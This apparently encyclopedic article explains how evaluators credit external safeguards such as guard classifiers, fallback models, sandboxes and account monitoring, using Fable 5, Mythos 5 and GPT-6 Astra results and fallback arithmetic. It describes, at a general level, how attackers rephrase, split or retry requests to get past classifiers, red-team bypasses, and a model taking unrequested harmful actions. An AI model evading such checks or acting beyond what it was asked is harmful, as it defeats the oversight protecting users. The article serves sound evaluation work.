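# Crediting External Safeguards in AI Safety Evaluations

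## How safeguards surround a model, and what it means to credit them

An AI safety evaluation tests how often an AI system produces harmful output and how much damage that output could do. The system usually consists of several programs. In a commercial chatbot, a large language model, which is a neural network, writes the text. The company surrounds it with filters that check the user's messages and the model's replies, and often with a second, weaker model that takes over when a filter flags a message or reply. Crediting an external safeguard means counting the protection from this surrounding software towards the measured safety of the service. Two evaluators can put the same questions to the same model and publish different risk figures because only one of them credited the safeguards.

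The *model* is the trained network alone. The *deployed system* is everything that handles a user's request: the model, its safeguards, any fallback model, tools and access rules. An *external safeguard* is a protective component outside the model, and the *test configuration* is the exact set of components the evaluator had switched on.

### The path of one request

When a user asks Claude Fable 5, a model that Anthropic released in June 2026, a question about virology, classifiers check the request before the model starts to answer. A classifier is a program that sorts its input into classes, in this case allowed and not allowed. A *guard classifier* is a classifier that is itself a machine-learning model. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, the check also covers files, web search results, the assistant's memory and material from connected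 applications, so an attached document can trigger a block by itself.

If the request passes, the model starts to answer. The user sees the text as the model produces it, so an output filter has to act before the answer is complete. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a guard classifier that estimates, after every token (a word or part of a word), how likely the complete answer is to be harmful, and stops the stream once the estimate crosses a threshold. Some answers look harmless without the question, so *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) replaces the separate input and output classifiers with one that reads the answer together with its prompt. Running a strong classifier on all traffic takes a lot of compute, so the paper also uses a lightweight first stage to screen every exchange and pass suspicious ones, about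 10% of traffic in one version, to a stronger second stage that decides whether to block.

A block can end in a plain refusal, but on Fable 5 it usually leads to a *fallback model*, a second and usually weaker model that answers instead. Anthropic currently sends blocked biology requests to Claude Opus 5 and blocked requests about offensive hacking to Claude Opus 4.8. The user sees a notice, and the conversation stays on the Opus model, which has its own safeguards and may block the request again. If the block comes partway through an answer, the user keeps the part that has already arrived. *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5* (Bricken, Murag and Grace, 2026) explains that the fallback model then continues from that part. An evaluator who scores every blocked request as "no output" would be wrong about these cases.

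Software companies that use the model through Anthropic's programming interface have to set up the fallback themselves on every call, and Bricken and colleagues warn that programmers forget to do this for retry buttons and sub-agents. The request is then refused, which is inconvenient but not unsafe. Still, two customers using the same model can have systems that are set up differently, and a test of one system is weak evidence about the other until someone has compared them.

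The last safeguard, account monitoring, works over days. OpenAI's *Safety checks*, a guide for developers, describes the procedure for GPT-5. OpenAI sorts requests by risk, and an organisation that repeatedly reaches the high levels gets an error and a warning e-mail. If it continues past a deadline, usually seven days, it loses access. OpenAI can also delay answers to a suspect user until further checks finish, or block that user. This monitoring does little to prevent the first harmful answer. It targets repeated misuse, so a test that sends each prompt once from a clean account cannot measure its effect.

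### Inside the model and outside it

Developers also train protection into the model itself. OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* includes among the company's defences training the model to refuse harmful requests or respond to them safely. With GPT-5, OpenAI moved from plain refusal towards "safe-completions". This training rewards a safe answer instead of a yes-or-no verdict on the user's intent, so the model may discuss a sensitive topic in general terms and leave out the detail that would help someone act on it.

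Trained refusal goes wherever the model's weights go, though further training can weaken it, while a classifier stays on the company's servers. The two can be hard to tell apart from the outside. Bricken and colleagues document that a classifier block and a refusal by the model both reach the customer with the status "refusal", and only an additional field, which may be empty, names the classifier responsible. A tester who simply counts refusals through the interface may therefore credit the model with blocks made by the classifier.

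External safeguards also differ from one another. *SoK* (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) surveys defences against jailbreaks, which are prompts that get round a model's safety measures. It sorts these defences by position (before, during or after the model's processing) and by method (fixed rules, statistical models, or another large language model acting as a judge). Blocklists and hash-matching, both of which appear in OpenAI's *Keeping users safe in the age of AI* (2025), are fixed rules. Hash-matching compares a short fingerprint of a file with the fingerprints of known prohibited files. It always gives the same result for the same file, but it cannot detect material that nobody has listed. A guard classifier can recognise new material, but it makes errors that nobody can list in advance.

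A *sandbox* restricts which files and processes a model can reach through its tools, as OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes it. It does this without judging content and regardless of what the model intends. A proof checker, which is one kind of formal checker, accepts a mathematical proof only if every step follows from fixed rules. These safeguards need different kinds of evidence. For a guard classifier, evaluators need error rates over many varied cases. An average matters little for a sandbox or a proof checker because one reproducible hole is enough to defeat it, so it is more useful to search for such a hole.

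The line between a model and its external safeguards is slightly blurry. The final system of Cunningham and colleagues includes a linear probe, a very small classifier that takes the model's internal activations as input. The probe counts as an external safeguard because the developer can switch it off without changing the model. But its output is meaningful only for the model whose activations it was trained on, so evidence about it would not carry over to a successor model.

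### Rates, layers and credit

Every filter makes two kinds of error. The *miss rate* is the share of harmful cases that a safeguard lets through, and the *false-alarm rate* is the share of harmless cases that it blocks. Moving the threshold lowers one and raises the other. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a "safety margin", a band of probably harmless requests that the company deliberately blocks to miss fewer harmful ones. At launch, Fable 5's margin covered nearly all biology. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that the company retrained the classifier in August and, by its own tests, cut biology fallbacks by about 85%. The company gave no figure for misses, saying only that the new classifier still generally triggers on harmful and dual-use research content.

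False alarms matter to safety because they limit which safeguards a company can deploy. Akinrele and Gowda (2026), in *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent*, point out that harmless prompts dominate real traffic, so even a modest false-alarm rate can make a safeguard unusable. At a million harmless requests a day, a false-alarm rate of one per cent would wrongly block ten thousand of them.

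The *attack success rate* describes the whole system. Wang and colleagues count an attack as successful when the safeguard allows the exchange and a *judge*, a model or classifier that scores outputs during the evaluation, classifies the response as harmful. A system can therefore have a low attack success rate even if its filter has a high miss rate, because the model may refuse most of what the filter lets through.

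*Residual risk* is the risk that remains with all safeguards in operation. It depends on the attack success rate, how many people try, and what they could do with an answer. *Safety credit* is the reduction in measured risk that an evaluation attributes to a component. Developers were formally giving such credit by 2024, when the *o1 System Card* (OpenAI, 2024) limited deployment to models whose "post-mitigation score", the risk rating after safeguards, was medium or lower. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* likewise judges the likelihood of severe harm with threat models that "take our safeguards into account".

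The practice rests on the idea of *defence in depth*, which means using several imperfect barriers so that harm has to get past all of them. Sharma and colleagues borrow the "swiss cheese" picture from accident research, in which each slice has holes and trouble gets through only where the holes line up. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the layers for GPT-6 Astra, the company's most capable public model, are trained refusals, classifiers and offline detection of misuse. An added layer helps less if its holes are in the same places as those of the other layers.

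Layering safeguards also makes it hard to divide credit among them. If the model refuses a request that the input classifier would have blocked anyway, removing either safeguard alone would not change the result, so neither looks necessary. Sharma and colleagues measured attack success on a sample of prompts from their red-teaming programme, which paid outsiders to attack the system. The success rate was about 16% for a model without safety training, 14% with trained refusal, 2% with an input classifier added, and 0.5% with an output classifier as well. In that order, the input classifier cut the rate by a factor of seven and the output classifier by a factor of four. If they had added the output classifier first, the split would probably have been different, but the final rate would still have been 0.5%.

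### A thousand harmful requests

For example, an evaluator might send 1,000 harmful requests to a model, which refuses 950 and answers 50. If an output classifier blocks 45 of those answers, five reach the user.

| Quantity | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Harm rate of the model | 50 / 1,000 | 5% |
| Miss rate of the classifier, on these answers | 5 / 50 | 10% |
| Harm rate of the deployed system | 5 / 1,000 | 0.5% |
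| Safety credit for the classifier | 5% − 0.5% | 4.5 percentage points, a factor of ten |

Both harm rates are correct, but they measure different things. The 5% rate is the one to report when assessing whether the safety training worked, or what to expect wherever the classifier is missing. OpenAI runs its main content-safety tests on Astra without system-level safeguards to assess the training, and states in the system card that its jailbreak section measures only one layer of protection. The 0.5% rate is what users of the service face, provided they use it in the configuration that the evaluator tested. Neither rate measures capability. When the biosecurity organisation SecureBio measured what Astra can do in biology, it worked with OpenAI's production classifiers off and, for some tests, used a version of the model without the biology refusals.

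Neither figure measures how much harm would follow from an answer. Five leaked answers could all repeat material already in a textbook. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, separates evaluations of a model's outputs from contextual evaluations, which test whether access to the model makes a malicious person more likely to succeed.

If the evaluator ran all 1,000 requests through the complete system and counted five harmful answers, 0.5% is a measurement. If the evaluator could test only the model, found a 5% rate of harmful answers, and took the classifier's 90% catch rate from the developer, 0.5% is an estimate. The tenfold reduction then depends on a test the evaluator didn't run, perhaps with different requests and a different threshold. The 50 harmful answers that the model's training failed to prevent are an unusual sample, and a classifier that catches 90% of ordinary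 harmful text may do worse on them.

Even the direct measurement is imprecise. With 45 catches out of 50, a standard 95% confidence interval for the miss rate runs from about 4% to 21%, so the true reduction could be fivefold or more than twentyfold. Outside testing helps if the testers publish what they found. Anthropic reports that the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested two versions of Fable 5's safeguards and agreed that they are "extraordinarily strong". This is encouraging, but an evaluator needs a number to calculate how much the safeguards reduce risk.

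The figures published by Sharma and colleagues depend on similar conditions. The system that reached 0.5% was a prototype that refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Anthropic's chat service. Improved classifiers did better on the same attacks while refusing roughly 1.74% of traffic, but nobody had designed those attacks to beat them. In a separate test, which used automatically generated jailbreaks about chemical weapons, classifiers cut the success rate from 86% to under 5%. Trained refusal alone had let through 14% in the first test and 86% in the second. The requests, model version and grading all differed between the two tests, so a "model's harm rate" means very little without them.

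A component's own test scores can miss failures elsewhere in the system, as one episode from the red-teaming shows. A participant seemed to have beaten the system completely, but an investigation found that the output classifier had flagged the text correctly. A programming error had let up to 128 more tokens through after the flag, and the classifier's miss rate would not have revealed it.

### From moderation filters to constitutional classifiers

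Early external filters were simple. Wang and colleagues describe one type that measured how improbable a prompt was as ordinary language. It could catch attacks that relied on strings of gibberish, but not fluent ones. Other filters, such as OpenAI's moderation classifier, classified text as harmful or not. Akinrele and Gowda trace the layered approach through OpenAI's 2023 system card for GPT-4, which combined measures in the model with system-level controls and monitoring. They also cite Llama Guard, a separate moderation model from Meta that labels both prompts and answers.

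Constitutional classifiers, which Anthropic introduced in January 2025, are named after a written list of rules about permitted and prohibited content. A language model generates training examples from the rules, and developers can cover a new danger by amending the list. *OpenAI adds threat filter to its smartest models* (Gülen, 2025) reports that in April 2025 OpenAI put a "safety-focused reasoning monitor" around its o3 and o4-mini models to catch requests about biological and chemical threats. According to CADE's *OpenAI deploys new safeguards for AI models to curb biothreat risks*, the monitor blocked 98.7% of risky prompts in simulated tests, but this figure doesn't account for users who rephrase and try again. That omission is serious because a person with a harmful purpose has every reason to rephrase.

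The other obstacle was overhead. The improved classifiers of January 2025 added 23.7% to the computing needed to run the model and raised refusals on production traffic by 0.38 percentage points. A year later Cunningham and colleagues reported a system with a flag rate of 0.05% that needed one fortieth as much computing as their own single-stage classifier. With overhead that low, a company can screen everything. By September 2026 OpenAI had added monitors for Astra that check the model's reasoning and actions whenever it uses tools, and it named its safeguards as the reason it considered a model with critical hacking ability safe enough to release. Anthropic had released Fable 5 to the public on similar grounds. Both release decisions already depended on giving safety credit to components outside the model.

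## Counting the model alone, the whole system, or both

In June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, two products with identical weights (the numbers a neural network learns in training). Anthropic gives Mythos 5 only to vetted partners and lifts the relevant safeguards for them. Anyone can use Fable 5, but classifiers screen its traffic, and at launch the requests they blocked went to Claude Opus 4.8 instead. *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, the launch announcement, describes Fable 5 as a model Anthropic has "made safe for general use". Since the two products share the same weights, whatever made Fable 5 safe must lie outside them.

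Scoring the model alone gives both products the same result, while scoring the deployed systems will probably show that the public product is much safer. There are good arguments for each approach, and some evaluators prefer to publish both figures.

### The argument for scoring the model alone

Safeguards can change after a model's release even though its weights stay the same. A company can retune a classifier or exempt a customer from it at any time, and someone who steals the weights doesn't get the filters. A score for the model alone still applies in all these cases, but a score for the whole system may be out of date within weeks. Anthropic suspended Fable 5 in 2026 and then brought it back with extra safeguards. Mercor's *Fable 5 is back, here's what changed* compares the two releases on APEX-SWE, a set of software engineering tasks. Fable 5's score fell from 69.67% to 50.33% on tasks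 that involve diagnosing faults from a running system's records, but by only two points on integration tasks.

A developer also needs to know how dangerous the unprotected model is before deciding how much protection it needs. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the two models shows that the company followed this order for biological and chemical weapons. Red-teamers and trial participants used a version of the model without its harmlessness safeguards. Anthropic then decided to treat Mythos 5 as able to give significant help to people with basic technical training who want to make known weapons, and applied classifiers, access controls and other protections to match. If the company had tested only the filtered product, a low score could have suggested that the filter was unnecessary.

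Models are also easier to compare without safeguards. If a new model scores lower than its predecessor when both are tested with filters on, the new model may be less capable, or its filter may be stricter.

"The model alone" can mean the model as released, with its trained refusals, or a "helpful-only" version that rarely refuses, and the two can give very different harm rates. A score from testing the model without external safeguards also overstates the risk from public use, often by a lot. If a release rule counted only that score, better classifiers wouldn't help a company meet it, and the company would have to withhold any model with dangerous knowledge, however well guarded.

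### The argument for scoring the deployed system

Members of the public, including those who mean harm, normally use a model only together with its filters, tools and instructions, which can cause harm as well as prevent it. *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026), a guide from Singapore's AI safety institute, gives the example of a model that makes things up. It might invent a historical fact in general use or a refund policy in a customer-service chatbot, and a system that can act could pay the wrong refund. The institute therefore recommends that evaluators access the system as its users do and reproduce its tools, guardrails and filters in the test environment.

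A system can also make a capable model harmless by restricting its outputs. *AI Safety Is a Category Error*, an online commentary, describes a hypothetical product that can output only "HotDog" or "Not HotDog". Even if the model inside could give detailed hacking instructions, nobody could get them from this product.

In *AI safety is not a model property*, a 2024 essay mainly about misuse published in AI as Normal Technology, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that whether a request is harmful usually depends on facts the model doesn't have. A phishing e-mail, for example, can be an ordinary e-mail whose malicious part is behind a link or in an attachment, which the attacker needn't show to the model. To make a model refuse all phishing e-mails, a developer would have to make it refuse to write e-mails, including honest marketing. Biology poses the same problem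 because most questions a bioterrorist would ask concern synthetic biology in general. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that, with a few exceptions, nobody can properly ask whether a model is safe without specifying where and how people will use it, and that the main defences against misuse have to lie outside the model.

This supports scoring the deployed system, but it casts doubt on some of the filters that such a score would credit. A guard classifier receives the same e-mail as the model and has just as little information about the link. Narayanan and Kapoor put more trust in defences at the point of attack, such as e-mail scanners and lists of malicious web addresses. They also favour reviewing accounts after the fact, because hundreds of queries may show a pattern that a single query doesn't. By their argument, an evaluation that covers only the developer's service is still too narrow.

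Narayanan and Kapoor admit some exceptions. Sexual images of children are harmful whatever anyone does with them, so a model should refuse to make them, and they put the output of memorised copyrighted material in the same group. Cullen (2024), in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, replied that it sometimes makes sense to intervene in the model and sometimes in the system or its surroundings, and that blanket statements against either are unhelpful. The two sides are closer than their titles suggest. Narayanan and Kapoor still see a use for red-teaming a model, but they want red-teamers to find out what it lets attackers do that they couldn't do before, because someone can always misuse a model.

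In their 2024 essay, Narayanan and Kapoor pointed out that information on creating pathogens was already on the internet and that the difficult steps lay elsewhere. That premise is weaker now. In a 2026 exercise that Anthropic describes, six teams, each with a biologist and an expert in using language models, worked with Mythos 5 on protecting rice from an imaginary engineered fungus. Two of the three teams without a specialist in plant disease did better than all three teams that had one. Six teams is a very small sample, but if a model can stand in for a specialist, its own ability makes a large difference to the risk, and evaluators need to measure it.

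### The argument for reporting both

Publishing both figures lets readers see how much depends on the safeguards. Suppose two services each have a harm rate of 1% with safeguards on, but without them one has a rate of 2% and the other 60%. Their users face the same risk today, but users of the second service would face far more if its safeguards failed, which readers couldn't tell from the system scores alone. If readers saw only the model scores, they might think the second service was already thirty times as risky as the first.

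Lack of access makes it hard in practice to evaluate the model alone. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, a 2026 article in the newsletter The Batch, points out that independent evaluators could not test Mythos 5 because Anthropic did not release it publicly. The company did share it with the UK AI Security Institute, the British government's testing body. Everyone else has to rely on Anthropic, or a tester it chose, for the bare-model figure.

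Two figures are also useful only if readers know the test configuration behind each. Evaluators already have this problem with ordinary settings, such as how a model manages a long conversation. François Chollet, who created the ARC-AGI tests, acknowledged "a potential parity issue" when OpenAI and Anthropic models ran under different settings on ARC-AGI-3, a test of learning in unfamiliar environments. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he considers different settings acceptable "as long as the settings and the cost are clearly reported". For a product with a fallback model, the reported settings would have to include which model took over and how often.

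### Which version Anthropic tested

Anthropic chose between Mythos 5 and Fable 5 test by test and notes the choice in the system card.

| Evaluation | Configuration |
|---|---|
| Red-teaming and uplift trials on biological and chemical weapons, and automated tests on known biological agents | An earlier helpful-only version |
| Automated tests on designing new biological sequences | Final Mythos 5 |
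| Hacking ability | Mythos 5, all safeguards off |
| Resistance of the hacking safeguards to attack | Fable 5, or Opus 4.8 with very similar safeguards |
| Ordinary harmful requests | Mythos 5 and Fable 5 |
| General ability | Mythos 5 on some benchmarks, Fable 5 on others, both on a few |

These choices mostly make sense. For hacking, Anthropic argues that the unprotected model's abilities matter most for assessing risk and are also what approved partners can use. For ordinary harmful requests, it discusses Mythos 5 in more detail because that gives the more conservative picture.

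Fable 5's additional classifiers did not measurably improve its results on harmful requests. The test covers 16 areas of Anthropic's usage policy in seven languages. Through the programming interface, Mythos 5 gave a harmless response to 97.09% of the prompts and Fable 5 to 96.94%, a difference within the margin of error. The classifiers cover hacking, biology, chemistry and some kinds of AI development, so presumably few of these prompts triggered them. When Anthropic added the instructions that its own chat service gives the model, Fable 5's figure rose to 98.51%, so the instructions had more effect on this test than the classifiers did. The deployed system's score therefore depends on whether people use the chat service or build their own product. Anthropic calls its Fable 5 results a snapshot from early June because it updates these components separately from the model.

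On some tests, a separate score for Fable 5 would mean little. In ProgramBench, for example, a model receives a finished program and has to write new source code that behaves the same way. The hacking classifiers block this kind of work, so a Fable 5 score would largely have been a score for Opus 4.8, and Anthropic reports a result only for Mythos 5.

### Does Fable 5 add anything for a hacker?

Anthropic also left out Fable 5's scores on hacking tests, and justifying this omission takes a longer inference. The best evidence for it comes from ExploitBench, in which a model gets a vulnerable version of V8, the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine, and tries to turn the vulnerability into a working attack. Automatic checks award up to 16 flags for progress, from causing a crash to running any code the attacker likes. Mythos 5 captured an average of 10.75 flags and Opus 4.8 captured 5.56. Fable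 5's safeguards flagged 407 of 410 episodes (five attempts at each of 41 vulnerabilities, in two versions of the test), after an average of 27 turns.

Anthropic reports that the classifiers fired consistently across all the hacking evaluations it tested. Since Opus 4.8 takes over after a flag, the company reasons that Fable 5 performs almost identically to Opus 4.8 on such tasks and gives hackers no more help than Opus 4.8 does. Opus 4.8 was already on the market, so by this reasoning releasing Fable 5 added no hacking risk.

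The 27 turns are a weak point even without a clever attacker. The stronger model does the work until the episode is flagged, and the fallback model may then continue with that work in its context. If Mythos-level ability is most useful at the start, for example in understanding why a vulnerability exists, Opus 4.8 could get further from turn 28 than it would have alone. But the early turns may also be routine reading that helps very little. Anthropic could find out by letting Opus 4.8 finish the flagged episodes and comparing the result with its usual 5.56 flags. Nobody outside the company can make this comparison without Fable 5 scores.

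The larger problem is that the rate of 407 out of 410 applies to people who don't hide what they are doing. ExploitBench tasks are openly about building exploits, and the benchmark software does nothing to evade a classifier. A real attacker can reword the request, split it into harmless-looking pieces or start again after a block. The UK AI Security Institute's red-teamers, who tried to get past Fable 5's safeguards, obtained answers to single questions about exploitation within a few hours, though they could not reliably complete long attacks in the time they had.

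In one of Anthropic's own tests, an automated attacker tried to get short offensive tasks done. It succeeded on 57% of them with Opus 4.8 and its default safeguards, but on only 5% with Fable 5. By this measure, Fable 5 is much harder to misuse than the older model. However, Anthropic had designed the tasks so that models at the level of Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 could usually complete them, which meant that a failure pointed to a block rather than a lack of skill. This design was sensible for testing the safeguards, but it can't detect uplift on tasks that only the newer model can do.

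In a test on vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser, with the browser's own sandbox absent, Mythos 5 produced a full working exploit in 88.4% of attempts and Opus 4.8 in 8.8%. Suppose, purely as an illustration, that attackers get past Fable 5's classifiers one time in ten and otherwise succeed at Opus 4.8's usual rate. They would succeed in 0.1 × 88.4% + 0.9 × 8.8%, or about 17% of attempts, nearly double the rate with Opus 4.8 alone. At the ExploitBench miss rate of 3 in 410, the figure would be 9.4%, barely above 8.8%. The conclusion of no uplift is roughly right for undisguised requests, but for determined attackers it depends on a bypass rate that can't be estimated from the 410 episodes.

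### How outside evaluators scored Fable 5

Independent evaluators were mostly interested in ability, not harm, but they faced the same decision about safeguards. When a classifier blocked a test question sent through the API, they could turn on the fallback and let Opus 4.8 answer, or count the refusal as a wrong answer. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, switched to Opus 4.8 automatically. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* explains that the tool recorded the switch in a separate log entry rather than in the answer, so evaluators had to search the logs to find out which model had answered.

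| Evaluator and test | Treatment of blocked tasks | Fable 5's result |
|---|---|---|
| Vals AI, GPQA Diamond | Opus 4.8 answers | 93.18% |
| Vals AI, GPQA Diamond | Count as failures | 55.56% |
| Vals AI, overall index | Opus 4.8 answers | 75.14% |
| Vals AI, overall index | Count as failures | 74.92% |
| Artificial Analysis, Intelligence Index | Opus 4.8 answers | 64.9 |
| Agents' Last Exam, tasks without a switch | Left out | 22.8% |
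| Agents' Last Exam, all tasks | Opus 4.8 takes over | 22.0% |
| ARC Prize, verified tests | Not tested | None |

Vals AI, which tests models on professional and academic tasks, ran Fable 5 with Opus 4.8 as a fallback because Fable 5 frequently refused biology and hacking questions (*Claude Fable 5*, 2026). On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, Fable 5 ranked second under one scoring rule and 94th under another. The second-place result shows that Fable 5 is good at science, but a biologist using it without a fallback would be better served by many of the models it beat.

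Artificial Analysis (2026), which helped Anthropic evaluate Fable 5 before its release, published the score with fallback and reported how often the fallback happened, which lets readers estimate how Fable 5 would have scored on its own. Opus 4.8 handled about 8% of the index's tasks, mostly science questions. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult academic questions, Fable 5 scored 53%, more than seven points ahead of Opus 4.8, with 9% of the tasks going to the fallback. If Opus 4.8 got all of these right, Fable 5 on its own would have scored 44%, which could be below Opus 4.8. If Opus 4.8 did about as well on them as on the rest of the exam, Fable 5 would have scored about 49% and still led.

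Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks with checkable results, had refusals on about 35% of its tasks. The evaluators separately compared models on the tasks that Fable 5 had done alone. Fable 5 passed 22.8% of these, against 23.8% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 15.8% for Opus 4.8. This comparison gives a fairer picture of Fable 5's ability, but only for the kinds of work that its classifiers don't flag.

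ARC Prize produced no verified score for Fable 5. It keeps some test questions secret and requires companies whose models it tests to retain none of the data, but Anthropic keeps Fable 5 prompts and answers for at least 30 days by default. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, ARC Prize declined to submit its private questions under this rule. A safeguard can therefore prevent an evaluation as well as change its result.

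### The mixture formula

A score with fallback is a weighted average. If *f* is the share of tasks that go to the fallback model, *A* the main model's score on the tasks it keeps, and *B* the score on the tasks that go to the fallback, the deployed system's score *S* is

*S* = (1 − *f*) × *A* + *f* × *B*.

Counting refusals as failures means setting *B* to zero. On GPQA, Vals AI reports 93.18% for Fable 5 with the fallback and 55.56% with refusals counted as failures. The difference of 37.6 percentage points comes from questions that Fable 5 declined and Opus 4.8 answered correctly. The fallback therefore took at least 37.6% of the questions, and at most 44.4%, because Fable 5 answered 55.56% correctly by itself. About two fifths of the points in a score listed under Fable 5's name came from Opus 4.8.

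The same change of scoring rule lowers the score on Vals AI's overall index by 0.22 points. Few of the tasks in the index involve biology or hacking, so *f* is small and the blocked tasks have little effect on the score. The same arithmetic applies to any average over mixed tasks. If the score on one of ten equally weighted tests falls by 38 points and the others stay the same, the average falls by 3.8. A reader who sees only the average can't tell whether the safeguards slightly reduce performance in every field or make the product nearly useless in one.

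The same thing happens with harm rates, where it matters more. Anthropic says that fallback occurs in fewer than 5% of Fable 5 sessions on average. Even if the classifiers failed in all of those sessions, the share of all sessions with a harmful result could rise by at most five percentage points. But these are the sessions about hacking and biology, where a single failure could be very serious. An evaluator who averages over all traffic will find that the classifiers make little difference, whether they work well or badly. It is better to report the score and the share *f* separately for each risky field.

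In the formula, *A* and *B* are scores on two different groups of tasks, sorted by the classifier, so it is a mistake to replace them with the two models' overall scores. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of command-line tasks, Anthropic reports 88.0% for Mythos 5, 82.7% for Opus 4.8 and 84.3% for Fable 5, with 20.9% of Fable 5's trials falling back. With the overall scores, the formula predicts 0.791 × 88.0 + 0.209 × 82.7, or 86.9%, which is 2.6 points above Fable 5's measured score.

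Some of this gap may be chance, since the figures for Mythos 5 and Opus 4.8 each come from 445 trials. The classifiers may also flag harder tasks than average, or Opus 4.8 may do badly when it takes over a task partway through. If Fable 5 scored 88% on the trials without a fallback, the trials with one would have averaged about 70%. If the trials with a fallback reached Opus 4.8's usual 82.7%, Fable 5 would have scored about 85% on the rest. The published figures are consistent with both possibilities, so they can't show whether the fallback works badly or the remaining tasks were a little harder.

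Agents' Last Exam does publish separate scores, but they are hard to reconcile with its overall score. Tasks that switched to Opus 4.8 had a pass rate of 17.6%. If 35% of all tasks switched, the formula gives an overall rate of 21.0%. The reported rate is 22.0%, which the formula would give if only about 15% of tasks had switched. Perhaps the evaluators counted a refusal differently when they calculated the 35%, or weighted the tasks unequally. Evaluators can prevent this confusion by publishing the number of tasks in each group along with the scores.

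### Later models with a fallback

Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) also reports scores with fallback, this time for the successor to Fable 5 that Anthropic released in September. Vals AI used two fallback models, Claude Opus 5 and Opus 4.8, and this time published the number of affected tasks for some tests. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a fallback helped with 23 of 267 tasks, and counting these as failures lowers the score from 85.02% to 79.03%. On SRE Bench (SRE stands for site reliability engineering), fallbacks helped with 195 of 262 tasks, and the same recount lowers the score from 22.90% to 10.69%.

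These counts make it possible to split the SRE Bench score between tasks that Fable 5.1 handled alone and tasks with a fallback. A score of 10.69% on 262 tasks means 28 successes, all among the 67 tasks that Fable 5.1 handled alone, for a success rate of 42% on those tasks. The full score of 22.90% means 60 successes, so the other 32 came from the 195 tasks with a fallback, a rate of 16%. Neither the 42%, the 22.90% nor the 10.69% is a good measure of Fable 5.1's ability in this field. The 42% covers only a quarter of the tasks, and possibly the easier ones. The 22.90% mostly reflects work in which another model took part. The 10.69% measures how often Fable 5.1 succeeds at a task without being blocked, which is what a customer without a fallback would experience.

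Blocks often happen mid-task, which makes it harder to assign a result to one model. LatchBio's *When it answers, Fable 5.1 is strong* describes tests on analysing biological data. On most of its benchmarks, the majority of refusals came after Fable 5.1 had started the analysis. In the median case, the model had already produced about 1,900 tokens of output and run four commands. If a fallback model then finishes the job, both models contributed to the result. A log that records only "fallback used" doesn't distinguish this case from one where the first model did nothing.

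Classifiers can affect rankings too. Claude Opus 5, released in July, also has a fallback, but not for questions about biology and chemistry, because Anthropic considers the model less dangerous in those fields. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* reports that Opus 5 scored 61 on a later version of the Artificial Analysis index, while Fable 5 with fallback scored 60. A customer can use this comparison to judge which product works better, but it doesn't establish which underlying model is more capable, since part of Fable 5's score came from a weaker model.

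### Testing with the classifiers off

Official testers often take the opposite approach and switch the classifiers off. The UK AI Security Institute had early versions of Mythos 5 attack simulated company networks, and Anthropic reproduces the results in the system card. The model took over one network from start to finish in six of ten attempts, but it never fully took over a similar network with some basic security measures. The institute concluded that Mythos 5 can attack small, weakly protected networks once it has access to them. It also warned that its simulations have no human defenders responding to attacks.

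In 2026 the institute also tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with the company's hacking classifiers switched off. Such a test shows what the model can do, and sometimes what it tends to do, when only its own training restrains it. From this, OpenAI can learn how much its classifiers have to prevent. The model without classifiers is also close to what an attacker would have after defeating them completely, or what an approved customer would have if OpenAI removed them. If the model behaves well in the test, some of the protection doesn't depend on the classifiers.

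The same result doesn't measure how often Astra's public users meet this behaviour. On the public service, a classifier might stop the attack at the first step, halfway through or not at all, and a test without classifiers can't distinguish between these outcomes. The classifiers may not catch everything. Those that look for harmful requests have little to detect if a user gives the model a harmless task and the model takes a harmful action that nobody asked for. To learn about the public product, the institute would have to repeat the scenarios with the classifiers on, count the attacks they stopped, and note how far each one had got.

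## Measuring the safeguard itself

Repeating every test with the classifiers on takes time and usually requires the developer's cooperation, so evaluators often test a guard classifier by itself. They run it on texts that people have labelled as harmful or harmless and count its mistakes. The resulting miss rate may not be enough to calculate safety credit, because the guard may miss the model's own harmful answers more often than it misses harmful texts in the benchmark.

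### Recall, precision and F1

*Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters* (Xin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested six filters on 417 harmful prompts and 417 harmless ones on matching topics. For example, a request for bomb-making instructions was matched with one about the history of bomb technology. Llama Guard, Meta's moderation model, caught 96% of the harmful prompts (its *recall*), missed 4% (its miss rate), and wrongly flagged 6% of the harmless ones. Its *precision*, the share of flagged prompts that were harmful, was 94%.

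Most comparisons combine the two in a single score called F1, the harmonic mean of precision *P* and recall *R*:

F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*).

F1 is low if either precision or recall is low, and Llama Guard's was 0.95. But F1 doesn't show whether a filter misses too many harmful prompts or blocks too many harmless ones. Prompt Guard, another Meta filter, flagged every prompt in the test, so its recall was 100%, its precision 50% and its F1 0.67. InjecGuard let through more than half of the harmful prompts but wrongly flagged only 6% of the harmless ones, and its F1 was 0.60. Their F1 scores are close, even though nobody would deploy Prompt Guard if it behaved like this on real traffic and InjecGuard would get little safety credit.

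### When harm is rare

Half of the prompts in that test were harmful, but the share in real traffic is usually much lower. It is about 7% in ToxicChat, a set of real prompts from a public chatbot demo, according to Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency*. The share must be far lower still for a specific danger such as biological weapons. The table applies Llama Guard's error rates from the test by Xin and colleagues to 100,000 requests.

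| Share of requests that are harmful | Harmful requests caught | False alarms | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 48,000 | 3,000 | 94% | 0.95 |
| 7% | 6,720 | 5,580 | 55% | 0.70 |
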